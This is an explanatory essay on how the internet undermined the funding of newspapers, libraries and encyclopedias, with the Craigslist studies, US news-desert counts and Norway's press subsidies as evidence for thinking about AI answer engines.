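# How libraries, newsrooms and encyclopedias responded to the internet, and what their record suggests for AI

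## What knowledge institutions do and who paid for them

Libraries, newspapers and encyclopedias gather knowledge, check it and pass it on to people who could not collect it themselves. For most of the twentieth century each had a steady source of money. Advertisers and subscribers paid for newspapers, local taxpayers paid for public libraries, and households bought encyclopedias. From the mid-1990s the internet weakened these arrangements. Some of the services they paid for continued in a new form, governments rescued others, and some ended. Since late 2022 chatbots and AI search engines have begun to answer questions directly, often from text that the same institutions produced, so the earlier episode is a natural place to look for guidance.

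Epistemic infrastructure means the institutions, rules and collections through which a society produces, checks, selects, shares and preserves knowledge. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The information scientist John L. King says it has traditionally centred on systematic collecting by libraries, archives, museums and even zoos. The historian Paul Edwards took a broader view in *A Vast Machine* (2010), a book on climate data, describing "knowledge infrastructures" as networks of people, objects and institutions that generate, share and maintain knowledge. Mounier and Dumas Primbault, in *Sustaining knowledge and governing its infrastructure in the digital age*, credit that book with opening a field of research. The broader view can include newspapers, which collect little but produce a great deal. It can also include scholarly journals and the habit of citation, which *Research Integrity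 and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists with libraries as earlier ways of stabilising the record.

People rarely notice such arrangements when they work well. *Situated Epistemic Infrastructures* (Kelly, 2025) applies to language models the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's remark that infrastructure "becomes visible upon breakdown." The remark also applies to funding, since few newspaper readers in 1995 had reason to ask who was paying for the reporter at city hall.

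### Five functions

Knowledge institutions produce, check, select, give access to and preserve knowledge. When a city council votes on a sewer contract, for example, someone produces knowledge by attending the meeting or reading the contract. An editor checks it by calling the contractor to confirm the price. Putting the story on the front page ahead of forty others is selection. A cheap newspaper or a free copy in a reading room gives people access, and preserving the story lets a resident find it twenty years later, when the sewer fails.

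These are public functions, meaning they benefit people who do not pay for them. A resident who never buys a newspaper still gains if councillors behave better with a reporter present. Ed Vogel, the last reporter his Las Vegas newspaper had at the Nevada legislature, said in *Newspapers*, a chapter of a 2011 study for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), "If you're not there, it changes how legislators look at it." Because the benefit spreads widely, few individuals will pay the full cost of these services, and the money has usually come from elsewhere.

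Around 1995 three familiar institutions divided the functions roughly as follows.

| | Daily newspaper | Public library | Printed encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | Reporters gathered new facts, above all local ones | Very little | Experts summarised what others had found |
| Checking | Editors, printed corrections | Librarians judged sources more than single claims | Editors and expert contributors |
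| Selecting | Choice and placing of stories | Choice of books to buy | Choice and length of entries |
| Giving access | A cheap copy every day | Free loans, reading rooms, reference desks | Buyers of a set, and library visitors |
| Preserving | Clippings files, with libraries holding back issues | Copies in many buildings | A fixed record in each edition |
| Main payer | Advertisers | Local taxpayers | Households |

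### Where the money came from

American dailies sold 58.2 million copies a day in 1995, but most of their income came from advertising. Retail, classified and national advertising traditionally brought in about 80% of revenue, according to Kirchhoff's report for Congress, *The U.S. Newspaper Industry in Transition* (2011). Subscriptions and newsstand sales made up most of the rest. Classified advertisements, the small notices for jobs, cars and flats, accounted for 40% of print advertising in 2000. Landlords and tenants who used them were therefore helping to pay for news reporting, whether or not they read it. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, in which income from one activity pays for another. In *The Information Needs of Communities*, the FCC study, Waldman (2011) gives the example of a reader who bought the paper for the baseball scores and so helped pay the city hall reporter.

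Local monopoly made the subsidy large. In 1910, nearly 60% of American cities with a daily newspaper had competing dailies, but by 1971 only 2% did. With rivals gone, publishers raised their advertising rates by 253% between 1975 and 1990, while consumer prices rose 141%. By the late 1990s the industry's cash flow margin averaged 29%. Publishers did not have to spend any of this on reporting, and the amount they spent varied by owner.

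Public libraries in the United States got most of their money from local sources. *Public Libraries in the United States* (Chute, Kroe and colleagues, 1998) counted 8,981 library systems in 1995, with an income of about $5.6 billion. Local sources provided 78% of it, the states 12%, the federal government 1%, and gifts, fees and fines the rest. Residents borrowed 1.6 billion items that year, or 6.4 each. They also asked library staff 1.1 reference questions each, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *General statistics of public libraries, by population of legal service area*.

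The first-sale doctrine also supported libraries, though this support appeared in no budget. It lets whoever buys a copy of a work lend or resell it without permission, so a library could buy a novel once and lend it until it wore out. Libraries spent a little over 15% of their $5.2 billion in operating costs on their collections, or about 50 cents per loan. The cost per loan was so low partly because many of the borrowed books had been bought years before.

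Encyclopedia publishers depended on their salespeople. Encyclopaedia Britannica, the best-known English-language publisher, charged between $1,500 and $2,000 for its 32 volumes and sent salespeople to families' homes. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the company had revenue of $650 million and a sales force of 2,300 at its peak in 1989. Many buyers were parents who hoped the books would help their children at school. Their money also paid for long entries on subjects their children were unlikely to look up.

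### How the internet broke these arrangements

Unbundling is the separate sale, or free supply, of things once sold together. Bundling made sense for printed newspapers because printing and delivery were the main costs, and an extra page added little to either. Delivering flat listings, baseball scores and council news to the same doorstep separately would have cost far more. Online, each can be supplied on its own. A specialist site can offer only listings, with photographs and a search box, at a low price or none, as Craigslist did. Landlords go where tenants look and tenants go where the listings are, so once enough of both have moved, the rest follow. Readers unbundle too. Waldman notes that a fan can now get scores on a phone, updated by the second, without buying anything else. Each user gets a better service, but the newspaper still has to pay its reporters.

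Rough arithmetic shows how vulnerable reporting was to the loss of classified advertising. A newspaper with $100 of revenue in 2000 got about $80 from advertising, and about 40% of that, or $32, came from classifieds. At the industry's average margin, it had $29 left after costs. If the classifieds had vanished and nothing else had changed, it would have lost $3. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different samples, classified pages had costs of their own, and no newspaper lost all its classifieds overnight. But it explains how a very profitable business could run out of money for reporters while it still had most of its readers and other advertisers.

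The internet made copying and distribution almost free. By Kirchhoff's account, production and delivery made up about 30% of a newspaper's costs, and labour about half. Online publishing removes most of the 30%, but that expense had also kept competitors out. A press cost $4,000 to $5,000 in the 1840s and $80,000 in the 1880s, and each increase protected existing newspapers. Once anyone could publish, advertising space stopped being scarce and its price fell. Serving one more reader cost next to nothing, so a rival could charge nothing. The cost of the first copy, which includes reporting and editing, hardly changed.

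Cheap copying also let others reuse the work immediately. Newspapers had long reused each other's stories. In the 1840s the average American newspaper received 4,300 copies of other papers a year by post, free of charge, and editors reprinted what they liked. In the Columbia Journalism Review essay *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (2026), Alex Wright credits postal policy and loose copyright with much of the early growth of the American press. But an editor who reprinted a distant paper's story mostly reached people who would never have seen the original, whereas a copy on the web competes with the original for the same readers as soon as it appears.

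The two mechanisms affected institutions differently. Encyclopedia publishers were the clearest case of the second, because all their income came from selling sets. By October 1999 Britannica was putting its full text online for free, hoping to sell advertisements. Public libraries kept their tax funding, which had never depended on sales, but they had a legal weakness. Lending a digital file involves making a new copy, which the first-sale doctrine does not cover, so publishers could license electronic books instead of selling them.

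A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, shows a line or two of each and sends the reader on. The page's owner gets a visit and a chance to show an advertisement, sell a subscription or recruit a volunteer. An AI answer is text that a chatbot or search engine generates in place of the list of links or above it. The reader may never open the pages behind it, so their owners can lose the visit even when the answer cites them. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, traces a shift in authority from credentialed experts to volunteer communities to systems that write claims and pick the supporting sources themselves. A list of links also leaves disagreement between sources in view, whereas *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a finished answer with no visible trace of uncertainty, conflict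 or evidence makes its reader passive. This criticism applies less to answers that cite sources, and whether AI is a different kind of threat from the internet remains in dispute.

### How to read the record

An organisation and the function it performs can each survive without the other. Kirchhoff cites the media scholar Clay Shirky on this point: "Society doesn't need newspapers. What we need is journalism." The number of closed newspapers is therefore a poor measure of what a town has lost. In Bell, a working-class suburb of Los Angeles, the chief administrative officer was drawing a salary of $787,637 when the Los Angeles Times exposed the scandal in 2010. It had been going on since at least 2005. The Times had survived throughout, but no reporter regularly covered Bell's government in those years. Waldman thinks one regular reporter would have had a reasonable chance of saving taxpayers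 much of the $5.6 million that officials took, though nobody can test that for a single town.

In Connecticut, an online outlet took over Washington coverage from newspapers, but on a much smaller scale. About 15 reporters covered Washington for the state's newspapers around 2000, and by 2009 none did. The next year, a reporter for the Connecticut Mirror, a new online outlet, received credentials to cover Congress. Only a count of reporters that includes online outlets would show the drop from about 15 to one.

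A decline after 1995 was not necessarily caused by the internet. Daily newspaper circulation had already fallen from 62.8 million in 1985 to 58.2 million in 1995, and newsroom employment peaked in 1989. Television, the move to the suburbs and the disappearance of afternoon papers all came earlier. Later losses also had other causes, including the recession that began in 2007 and the debts that newspapers' buyers had taken on. The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Minneapolis Star Tribune were still making money when they went bankrupt, but their profits could not cover their loans. Britannica's sales also fell when few households had seen the web, from 117,000 sets in 1990 to 51,000 in 1994, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Britannica for Sale*. Its new rival was Microsoft's Encarta, an encyclopedia on a compact disc with a list price of $49.95.

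Researchers often deal with this problem by a difference-in-differences comparison. The method estimates the effect of an event by comparing the change in places exposed to it with the change in similar places that were not. Imagine, with invented numbers, that a free classifieds site opens in some cities in 2000 and stays out of others. In the cities with the site, the average newsroom shrinks from 40 reporters to 28 over five years, a loss of 12. In the cities without it, the average goes from 38 to 33, a loss of 5. The estimated effect of the site is the difference between the two changes:

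(28 − 40) − (33 − 38) = −12 + 5 = −7

A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all 12 lost jobs as the site's effect. Comparing the two groups in 2005 alone, 28 against 33, would have given an effect of 5 jobs, because it ignores that the first group started with larger newsrooms.

The estimate of 7 depends on the assumption that both groups would have lost reporters at the same pace if the site had never opened. That is easier to believe if newsrooms in both groups had been shrinking at the same pace through the 1990s. The assumption fails if the site's owners chose cities where newspapers were already in trouble. If those newsrooms had been heading for a loss of 9 anyway, the true effect would be 3.

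The difference-in-differences method also leaves out any damage the internet did in every city at once, because it counts only the extra damage in the exposed cities. If national advertisers were moving online everywhere, the effect of their departure is part of the 5 reporters lost in the comparison group, which the estimate subtracts. The estimate can therefore be right about one website and still understate what the internet as a whole did to newsrooms.

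## American local newspapers after classified advertising moved online

Researchers have made this kind of comparison using Craigslist, which Craig Newmark founded in San Francisco in 1995. It served only the Bay Area until 2000, then opened local sites one city at a time, reaching 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most advertisements were free to post, except job notices in some large cities and brokers' apartment listings in New York. Craigslist ran no news and no display advertising (the larger advertisements that appear beside news stories), so when it opened in a city, it competed with the local newspaper only for classified advertising.

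American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from circulation in 2000. Classifieds made up 40% of the advertising income, about $19.6 billion, or a third of advertising and circulation income combined. Yet few people bought a newspaper for the classifieds. "They weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars," the Stanford political economist Gregory Martin says in Butts (2025), *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. Local political reporting depended heavily on income from classifieds because it cost more to produce than sport or entertainment coverage and did not attract large numbers of readers.

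### Prices

A newspaper sells to readers and to advertisers, and the price it charges one group depends on what it earns from the other. In a hypothetical example, a publisher charges $150 a year for a subscription that costs $170 to print and deliver, but each subscriber also brings in $110 of advertising, $60 of it from classifieds. The low price makes sense because an extra subscriber is worth $90 a year. If classified income per subscriber halves, that falls to $60, and the publisher has less reason to keep the price down.

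Seamans and Zhu's *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (2010) used Craigslist's gradual expansion to study its effect on newspapers. It compared papers that relied heavily on classifieds with those that relied on them less, before and after Craigslist opened nearby. The published study, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), found that classified rates fell further at the more reliant papers. NYU Stern, where Seamans teaches, puts the drop at 20.7%. Subscription prices rose by 3.3% and circulation fell by 4.4%. Display advertising rates fell by 3.1% even though Craigslist sold no display advertising, perhaps because advertisers pay less to reach fewer readers.

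### Staff and political coverage

In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021) studied what publishers cut. They digitised the 1995 to 2010 yearbooks of the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, which list staff at more than 1,500 daily newspapers by name and job title. They treated papers that had a classified advertising manager in 2000 as the most dependent on classifieds. In a sample of 262 papers, those with such a manager ran about 35% more pages of classifieds than similar papers without one.

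Their main equation, slightly simplified, is a difference-in-differences comparison with one extra term:

jobs = β × (Craigslist has opened) + γ × (Craigslist has opened × paper has a classified manager) + newspaper effect + year effect + controls

The newspaper effect removes lasting differences between papers, such as size. The year effect removes changes common to all papers in a given year. β is the change at papers without a classified manager after Craigslist opened, and γ is the additional change at papers with one. The controls include the county's population and its number of internet providers, because Craigslist opened earlier in large, well-connected places.

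Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that Craigslist had favoured cities where newspapers were already shrinking. Once they allowed for population and internet providers, the year Craigslist arrived had no relation to the local paper's circulation, its staff or whether it had a classified manager. Staff numbers showed no separate trend in the years before the site opened. Craigslist also had little reason to time its openings by the condition of local newspapers. Newmark ran the company partly as a community service, and in 2010 a Delaware judge, in a case brought by its minority shareholder eBay, found that it made no great effort to maximise profits.

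Papers without a classified manager showed no clear change in staff. Papers with one lost about three more listed jobs than those without, or 14% of an average of 21. Across all newspapers, the average loss was 1.2 jobs, or 6%. The yearbook entries cover only part of the workforce, mostly managers, editors and production staff, so the study cannot show how many ordinary reporters left.

Papers that relied on classifieds cut the number of advertising managers by 23% and of news executives and editors by about 9%. The number of politics editors per paper fell by 0.15 from an average of 0.63, a drop of almost a quarter. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant change in the number of sports or entertainment editors. The papers printed as many pages as before, so each remaining editor had more space to fill.

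Political coverage shrank with the staff. The researchers searched more than 800 newspapers for the names of their own states' members of Congress and candidates. After Craigslist opened, mentions fell by about 30% at papers that relied on classifieds, compared with other papers. Coverage of the president and national party leaders did not fall. Newspapers can buy national stories from wire services, but nobody else was likely to write about the local member of Congress. Butts reports that in the finished study, mentions of politicians in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%. The 30% figure applies only to the papers most exposed to Craigslist, so the smaller figure is the better guide to a typical newspaper.

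Papers that relied on classifieds then lost readers. Their circulation per resident fell by about 4%, and two national surveys showed similar drops in local newspaper reading, in print or online. The two Craigslist studies disagree about the reason. Seamans and Zhu found that subscription prices rose, which would drive some readers away, but Djourelova and colleagues found no price rise. In their data, the people who stopped reading were those likely to be interested in the news pages, while people interested in classifieds were no more likely to stop than anyone else. This suggests that many readers left because the news got worse. Those who left did not replace the local paper with national news websites, radio or television.

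Djourelova and colleagues also measured split-ticket voting, in which people support different parties for different offices, by comparing Republican vote shares across offices in the same county and year. If 55% vote for the Republican presidential candidate and 48% for the Republican running for the Senate, the gap is 7 points. The gap narrowed after Craigslist opened, which means more people were voting along party lines. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway had used a similar measure in *Newspaper closures polarize voting behavior* (2018), their study of places that lost a paper altogether.

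The 2025 version of the study by Djourelova, Durante and Martin, published in *The Review of Economic Studies*, also reports that more ideologically extreme candidates ran for Congress and did better. Primary elections may plausibly explain this. In a general election, the party label tells voters roughly what a candidate thinks, but in a primary every candidate has the same label, so voters need reporting to tell them apart. Coverage fell most before primaries. Turnout did not change.

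Craigslist made newspapers thinner but did not, on its own, close them. Djourelova and colleagues found no effect on the number of newspapers in a county up to 2010.

### How many newspapers have closed

Thousands of American newspapers have closed. The Medill journalism school at Northwestern University publishes the most widely used count. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), a Local News Initiative article on Medill's latest report, gives 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 newspapers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. Almost 900 of them are dailies, which Medill defines as papers that publish at least three times a week.

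Medill also counts news deserts, meaning counties with no locally based source of professional news. There are now 238, up 26 from a year earlier, the largest increase in at least five years.

The pace of closures has changed less than this suggests. The 170 closures took place over about 14 months, or roughly 12 a month. Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report*, counted 148 newspapers lost to closures or mergers in the previous year, also about 12 a month. Even if the 170 leave out mergers, the increase is small. News deserts can multiply while closures hold steady, because a county becomes a desert only when it loses its last source. In 2025, 1,525 counties had a single source, usually a weekly paper. Metzger's model gave 249 of them a greater than 40% chance of becoming deserts within ten years. That implies at least 100 new deserts among those counties over the decade, or 10 a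 year, compared with 26 new deserts in the latest year.

Poynter (2025), Fortune (2025) and the Courier-Herald, a newspaper in Washington state, all covered Medill's 2025 report but gave different totals. Their figures do not all count the same thing.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 148 papers lost in a year | Metzger | Closures and mergers |
| 136 papers lost in a year | Poynter | Closures |
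| 8,891 papers in 2005, 5,419 in 2025 | Metzger, adding dailies to other papers | All local newspapers |
| 7,325 papers in 2005, 4,490 in 2025 | Fortune | Papers that are not dailies |
| 5,428 papers in 2025 | Courier-Herald | All local newspapers |
| 50 million people | Poynter, as people in news deserts | People in counties with one local source or none |

Fortune's 4,490 and the Courier-Herald's 5,428 are each eight or nine higher than Metzger's figures, probably because both came from a slightly earlier tally. Medill also revises its figures for past years. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reported 208 news deserts for 2024, and Metzger now gives 206. Subtracting closures from one year's total does not give the next year's total either. Taking 170 from 5,419 leaves about 5,250, well short of the next year's 5,400, and new papers are too few to fill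 the gap, so the researchers must have added or reclassified papers. These corrections are too small to matter to the long decline of about 40%, but a small change between two reports may be partly a change in the database.

Counting by county is also crude. Kennedy (2025), in *Digital startups are a bright spot in the latest 'State of Local News' report*, notes that in Massachusetts one small town may have a good news outlet while the next has nothing. A county count misses the second town's lack of news. It can also exaggerate a loss. The Courier-Herald gives the example of Asotin County in Washington, which counts as a desert because it has no outlet of its own, although the Lewiston Tribune covers it from across the Idaho border.

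### What places with few reporters lose

Waldman, who wrote the FCC study, now leads Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public policies to support local journalism. With Muck Rack, which maintains a database of journalists, the coalition estimates the number of full-time-equivalent local journalists. Its *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* gives a national figure of 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down 81% from about 40 in 2002. The 2025 figure was 8.2, but the method has since changed, so the drop in the last year may not be real. The new method is unlikely to explain the fall since 2002.

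Many counties that still have a news outlet get little reporting from it. Fewer than 8% of American counties are news deserts, but in the first three months of 2026 Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack found no education article that named a local community in 77% of counties, and no local health coverage in 76%. In counties with fewer than five journalists per 100,000 residents, almost one local article in five was about crime and justice, a share about 50% higher than in counties with more journalists.

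The index also links scarce reporting to weaker civic life. Counties in the bottom fifth for journalists per resident average 40 out of 100 on a scale that combines voter turnout, volunteering, charitable giving and civic involvement. Counties in the top fifth average 58, and those with no local outlet and less than one journalist per 100,000 residents average 23. Danny Hayes and Anusha Trivedi, political scientists at George Washington University, find in a working paper that states with weaker local news have lonelier residents, even after accounting for how rural the states are.

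These gaps do not show the effect of losing reporters. Metzger found that the typical news desert has a median household income of $61,595, against $77,719 nationally, and a higher poverty rate. Poorer places tend to have lower turnout whether or not they have a newspaper, and they are worse places to sell advertising. The Craigslist studies are better evidence because they follow the same places over time, although they cover newspapers that shrank rather than closed.

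The same problem affects estimates of the financial harm. Cities and counties sell bonds to pay for schools and sewers, and lenders may charge more where nobody is watching how officials spend the money. Rebuild Local News estimates that municipal borrowing costs are about 17% above average in states with fewer local journalists, and that the total harm to communities is at least $1.1 billion a year.

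A county that borrows $20 million at 4% to build a school, and repays $1 million of the principal each year, pays $8.4 million in interest over 20 years. If the 17% means 17% more interest, the county would pay about $1.4 million more, or an average of $71,000 a year, which might pay for a reporter.

Losing a reporter probably costs much less than the full difference in interest. On a 4% rate, a 17% increase adds 0.68 percentage points. But states with few journalists may also have weaker economies or heavier debts, for which lenders charge more. If the shortage of reporters accounted for a tenth of the difference, the county would pay about $143,000 extra over 20 years. A convincing estimate would need a difference-in-differences comparison between counties that lost their newspapers and counties that kept them.

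### Other explanations for the decline

Newspapers were losing readers long before Craigslist, but Metzger notes that their number and revenue had stayed fairly level until the early 2000s. A slow national loss of readers cannot explain why staff fell after Craigslist opened, and mainly at papers that depended on classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues still estimated a loss of about 1.2 jobs when they compared papers only with others in the same media market in the same year, which removes most of the effect of a regional recession.

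The Craigslist effect is well established, but it is small compared with the whole decline. Newspaper employment fell 75% between 2005 and 2024, from 365,460 to 91,550. Djourelova and colleagues attribute a 6% loss to Craigslist. Their figure covers a shorter period and fewer kinds of job, but the difference is too wide for Craigslist to have caused most of the decline. Newspapers also lost other advertising. Their advertising income fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010, from $49 billion to $26 billion. Classifieds had been worth about $19.6 billion, so even if every classified had disappeared, at least $3.4 billion of the fall came from other advertising. Butts attributes the later collapse to the combination of Craigslist with the display advertising sold by Google and Facebook.

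Debt and investment-firm ownership matter most for the large chains. Debt bankrupted two dailies that were still profitable. Ownership has also become much more concentrated. Metzger counts 3,995 newspaper owners in 2005 and just under 1,900 in 2025. The ten largest companies own 60% of dailies. One of them, MediaNews Group, has 165 papers and belongs to the investment firm Alden Global Capital. Dick Tofel, who co-founded the investigative news organisation ProPublica, told the Local News Initiative that city newspapers owned by financial firms are heading out of business because their owners offer no real prospect of long-term profit.

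Most recent closures have been at small chains and independent papers. The ten largest companies owned nearly a quarter of newspapers in 2025 but only a tenth of those that had disappeared in the previous year. The Wasatch Wave in Utah closed after 136 years when its owners retired. The Aurelia Star in Iowa closed after the county board voted to stop placing public notices in it. Governments pay to publish these notices, which subsidise small papers much as classifieds once subsidised large ones, except that local officials can withdraw them. A decade ago, by contrast, mass closures and mergers by big chains created many of the news deserts.

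Financial owners may do more harm to staffing than to the number of titles. McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) made severe cuts at their dailies in late summer 2026. It is hard to say how much the type of owner contributed to these cuts. Chains bought many papers because falling revenue had made them cheap, and those papers would probably have cut jobs under any owner. A fair test would compare them with papers in similar trouble that no chain bought.

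The rising price of newsprint helps to explain local newspapers' troubles over the last year, but not over the last two decades. Newsprint prices rose by nearly 18% in a year, about five times the rate of inflation, and by April 2026 the United States had only one producer left. Industry analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% over the same year. A small paper with revenue of $100 and costs of $97, a tenth of them for newsprint, would pay about $1.70 more for newsprint and lose $5 in revenue, turning a profit of $3 into a loss of $3.70. In this example, falling revenue reduces profit by about three times as much as the higher price of newsprint does, and revenue will keep falling even if newsprint prices come down. Local newspapers are also under pressure online, where traffic to their websites has dropped by half, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State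 of Local News Report* (2026).

### What has replaced the closed newspapers

New outlets have appeared in many cities, some of them very good. Most of the founders of the Colorado Sun, which started in 2018, were former Denver Post journalists. The Sun has since won a national Edward R. Murrow Award, one of the main American prizes for journalism. The Baltimore Banner, founded in 2022, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers, and publishes almost five times as much health coverage as the national average. Maryland, where the Banner is based, is among the five states that have lost the largest share of their papers since 2005, but it ranks sixteenth in journalists per resident, with 10.6 per 100,000.

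Vermont ranks first, with 19.1, thanks to a mix of new and old organisations that includes the digital outlet VTDigger and the weekly Seven Days. Even so, it has fewer than half as many local journalists per resident in 2026 as the country as a whole had in 2002.

Too few outlets have started to make up for the closures. Medill found 75 startups in the latest year and 170 newspaper closures over a slightly longer period. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports 287 startups between 2022 and 2026. A new outlet may also be much smaller than the paper it follows, or publish little original news. Patch, a network of local websites, had more than 11,000 sites in 2025, but Metzger counted only 535 with original local reporting. From 2023 to 2024, newspapers lost more than 1,200 journalists and digital publishers lost more than 1,800, so jobs have not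 simply moved online.

One less visible loss is informal training. *The Costs of the Newsroom Without the Room* (Spinner, 2026) reports that the Colorado Sun has no physical office, and that its editor, Dana Coffield, misses being able to ask a reporter to pull up a chair while she edits a story. Young reporters at the Post learned much of the job that way, and an outlet whose staff work from home across the state has to arrange such training deliberately.

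Most new outlets are in or near cities, while nearly 80% of news deserts are in rural counties. Metzger found that more than 90% of digital-only local news sites were in metropolitan counties. Of the $1.1 billion in the 10,000 largest journalism grants over five years, 98% also went to organisations in metropolitan areas. This is a serious gap for rural news, because non-profits run 44% of independent digital sites but fewer than 5% of newspapers.

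Subscriptions are unlikely to fill the gap in small places. The Baltimore Banner has about 820 paying subscribers for each journalist. At that ratio, an outlet in a county of 10,000 people would need one resident in twelve to subscribe to support one reporter. Fewer than one American in five pays for any news, and people in news deserts earn less than average. On average, fewer than half of residents in those counties can get the fastest fixed internet connections, which makes a digital replacement harder. Public radio has a better chance of reaching them because its signals cover 82% of news deserts, but Congress withdrew its federal funding in 2025.

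Non-profit replacements can be much smaller than the newspapers that closed, as in southern Illinois. Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen newspapers there in June 2026, and by the autumn a 130-mile stretch of five counties had essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. In October the Illinois Press Foundation and the journalism school at Southern Illinois University launched a non-profit replacement, Southern Illinois Source, with a starting grant of $100,000. It plans to employ students and freelancers.

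## Public money for news in Norway, Britain and the United States

Haramsnytt, a local newspaper on Norway's west coast, received NOK 1.3 million (about $130,000) from the state in 2025, according to the Norwegian Media Authority's list of grants (Medietilsynet, *Endelig tildeling av produksjonstilskudd 2025*, 2025). That is more than the whole starting grant of Southern Illinois Source. Norway pays newspapers directly, by a formula. In Britain, the BBC pays the salaries of reporters who work in private newsrooms. The United States sent federal money to public radio and television stations until Congress ended the funding in 2025.

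The amounts differ greatly. The Norwegian figures for grants and for NRK, the public broadcaster, come from a government budget letter, *Statsbudsjettet 2026 supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 1 til Medietilsynet* (2026). In the United States, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion, which was two years' funding, according to Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S*. Dollar amounts are converted at ten kroner to the dollar and $1.33 to the pound.

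| Scheme | Cost per year | Per resident | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, production grants to newspapers | NOK 456 million | NOK 81 | $8 |
| Norway, tax exemption for news | NOK 1.6 to 2.0 billion (rough estimate) | NOK 290 to 360 | $29 to $36 |
| Norway, NRK | NOK 7.8 billion | NOK 1,400 | $140 |
| Britain, Local Democracy Reporting Service | £6.6 to £8.3 million (rough estimate) | 10p to 12p | $0.13 to $0.16 |
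| United States, federal money for public broadcasting | $550 million | $1.60 | $1.60 |

Some of this money pays for music, drama and children's programmes on NRK and the American stations. The British figure, however, leaves out the BBC's own journalism.

### How Norway's support works

Norway gives production grants to small local papers in places with too few readers and advertisers to support them, and to papers that compete with a larger rival. The second group needs help because advertisers favour the paper with the most readers. The smaller paper then earns less, spends less on journalism and loses more readers, which drives away more advertisers.

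The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices state aid in Norway, approved the current scheme in *Production grant scheme for news and current affairs media 2023–2029* (2022), which lists the conditions for a grant. A paper must cover general news, have its own editor and charge its readers. It needs at least 700 subscribers, or 450 in some small and remote municipalities. It must publish at least 480 articles of its own a year, not counting copy from news agencies or other papers. A local paper without a larger rival can have no more than 5,700 subscribers, and a paper with a larger rival can have no more than 50,000. Companies that make more than about NOK 2 million a year after tax get nothing, and owners may take no more than NOK 500,000 a year in dividends.

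Parliament sets the total each year. The culture ministry, on the advice of the Media Authority (Medietilsynet), divides it among four categories: leading or sole local papers, local papers with a larger rival, national papers with a larger rival, and national niche papers. Medietilsynet then works out each grant, which includes a fixed sum set by the ministry. Leading and sole local papers with fewer than 3,700 subscribers get an addition. Papers in the other categories also get a share of what remains, in proportion to their income from readers.

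Suppose, with invented numbers, that three local papers with larger rivals share NOK 10 million. Each receives a fixed NOK 1 million, and they divide the remaining NOK 7 million in proportion to their income from readers. If those incomes are NOK 20 million, 12 million and 8 million, the papers' total grants are NOK 4.5 million, 3.1 million and 2.4 million. If the middle paper has 6,000 subscribers and its rival has 12,000, it is 50% of the rival's size. Its grant is cut by 2.25% for each percentage point above 45%, or 11.25% in total, which leaves about NOK 2.75 million. Most papers' grants also cannot exceed 40% of their operating costs.

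A paper that persuades more people to pay gets both their money and a larger grant, because the grant rises with reader income. Norwegian officials considered basing grants on a paper's costs instead, but rejected the idea because publishers would have had a reason to inflate their costs. Canada's tax credits are based on costs and refund part of journalists' wages.

The tax exemption is worth roughly four times as much as the grants. Norwegians pay no value added tax on newspapers, while the standard rate is 25%. Readers paid newspapers NOK 8.1 billion in 2025, according to Medietilsynet's *Økonomien i norske aviser 2021–2025* (2026). If publishers added 25% to their prices and readers kept buying as before, the state would collect about NOK 2.0 billion. If publishers kept their prices and paid the tax themselves, it would collect about NOK 1.6 billion. Most of the exemption's value goes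 to papers with large sales, including national titles such as VG and Aftenposten that are too big for a grant.

### What happened to Norwegian newspapers

Norway has not had the newspaper closures that the United States has. It had 255 paid newspapers in 2024, five more than the year before, according to Medietilsynet's *Mediemangfoldsregnskapet 2025* (2026). Six papers joined the official circulation count and one left it. Digital payments from readers rose from 21% of newspaper revenue in 2021 to nearly 37% in 2025.

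The support reaches very small places. In 2025, 70 papers with a circulation of between 1,000 and 4,000 received grants as the leading or only paper in their area. Most are weeklies. The 70 papers had the equivalent of 316 full-time staff, an average of four or five each, and their average grant was about NOK 1.3 million.

There is no credible comparison group to show how much of this the grants caused. Every Norwegian paper that meets the conditions can apply, and those that do not qualify are mostly larger or more profitable. Comparing Norway with the United States does not help much either, because the two countries differ in income, language and reading habits.

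The EFTA Surveillance Authority relied on the papers' financial accounts to argue that the grants matter. Medietilsynet found that 157 recipients lost NOK 350 million on their operations in 2025 before the grants. The grants and other income turned this into a pre-tax surplus of NOK 174 million. But a loss before grants does not prove that a paper would have closed without them. These papers spent about NOK 2.5 billion, so they could have broken even by cutting costs by 14%. At a weekly with four or five staff, a cut of that size might mean losing more than half a job. The grants plausibly preserve some reporting at most of these papers and keep only the weakest from closing.

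In 2020 the Norwegian government gave small local papers an extra NOK 30 million, and Medietilsynet found that the money contributed to unusually high profits in 2021. The papers spent more in 2022 and 2023, and their profits fell. This suggests that publishers spend higher grants after a delay. But papers without grants also became less profitable in 2022, and the spending figures do not separate reporters from printing.

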